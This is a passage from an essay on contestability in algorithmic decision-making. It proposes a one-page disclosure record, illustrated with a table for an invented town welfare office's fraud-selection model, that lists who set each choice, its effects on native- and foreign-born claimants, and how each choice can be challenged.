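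The method doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how to put a number on the harm a refused loan does to an applicant. If the lender supplies that number, its view of the harm shapes every option people see. It also matters who judges the options. The 85 people surveyed by Tong and colleagues judged concrete options too, but they were not recruited as patients whom such a system would affect.

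A right of appeal does not replace a say in the rules. In a survey described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased trust in welfare AI, and benefit recipients still rejected the AI. This is understandable, since a recipient who wins an appeal ends the investigation into her but leaves the cutoff unchanged for everyone else.

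### A one-page disclosure record

People can contest a setting only if they know it exists, who chose it and who can change it. Model cards cover some of this, but they don't name the decision-maker or offer a way to object. The record below does both for the invented welfare office. In this example, the town has an independent auditor and a panel of claimants with the right to put questions on the town council's agenda.

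A useful record has to include embarrassing entries, such as a choice that nobody made or a limit that the model exceeds. Here the gap in needless investigations is 15 percentage points, three times what the town council said it would accept. Raising the cutoff to 60 would bring the gap below five points, but the office would find 70 violations among the 2,000 people instead of 110. The claimants' panel could present that choice to the council without technical help. Where the table gives two figures for a setting, the first is for people born in the country and the second is for people born abroad.

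| Choice | Who made it | Alternatives tried | Effect by group | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model to select people for investigation | Town council, by public vote | Random checks | Model investigates 15% and 30%, and finds 24 violations per 100 investigations; random checks treat both groups alike and find 8 | Yearly public vote on renewal |
| Label: any overpayment, including honest mistakes | Head of benefits | Deliberate fraud only | 67% of people flagged were born abroad; 58% with the alternative | Panel can put the label on the council's agenda |
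| Training data: random checks, 2022 to 2025 | Data team | Adding cases from tip-offs | Tip-offs raised the share born abroad from 67% to 74% | Recipients can correct their own records; panel can question the sampling |
| Objective: smallest average prediction error | Nobody; software default | None | Unknown | Panel can ask the auditor to test alternatives |
| Cutoff: 40 | Head of benefits | 20 and 60 | Needless investigations: 11% and 26% at 40; 36% and 57% at 20; 2% and 7% at 60 | Panel can put the cutoff on the council's agenda |
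| Cost ratio: never stated | Nobody | None | Past decisions imply 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 | Council must adopt a ratio within three months |
| Disparity tolerance: five points in needless investigations | Town council, before testing | Ten points | Gap is 15 points, so the model fails | Any recipient can ask the auditor to suspend the model |
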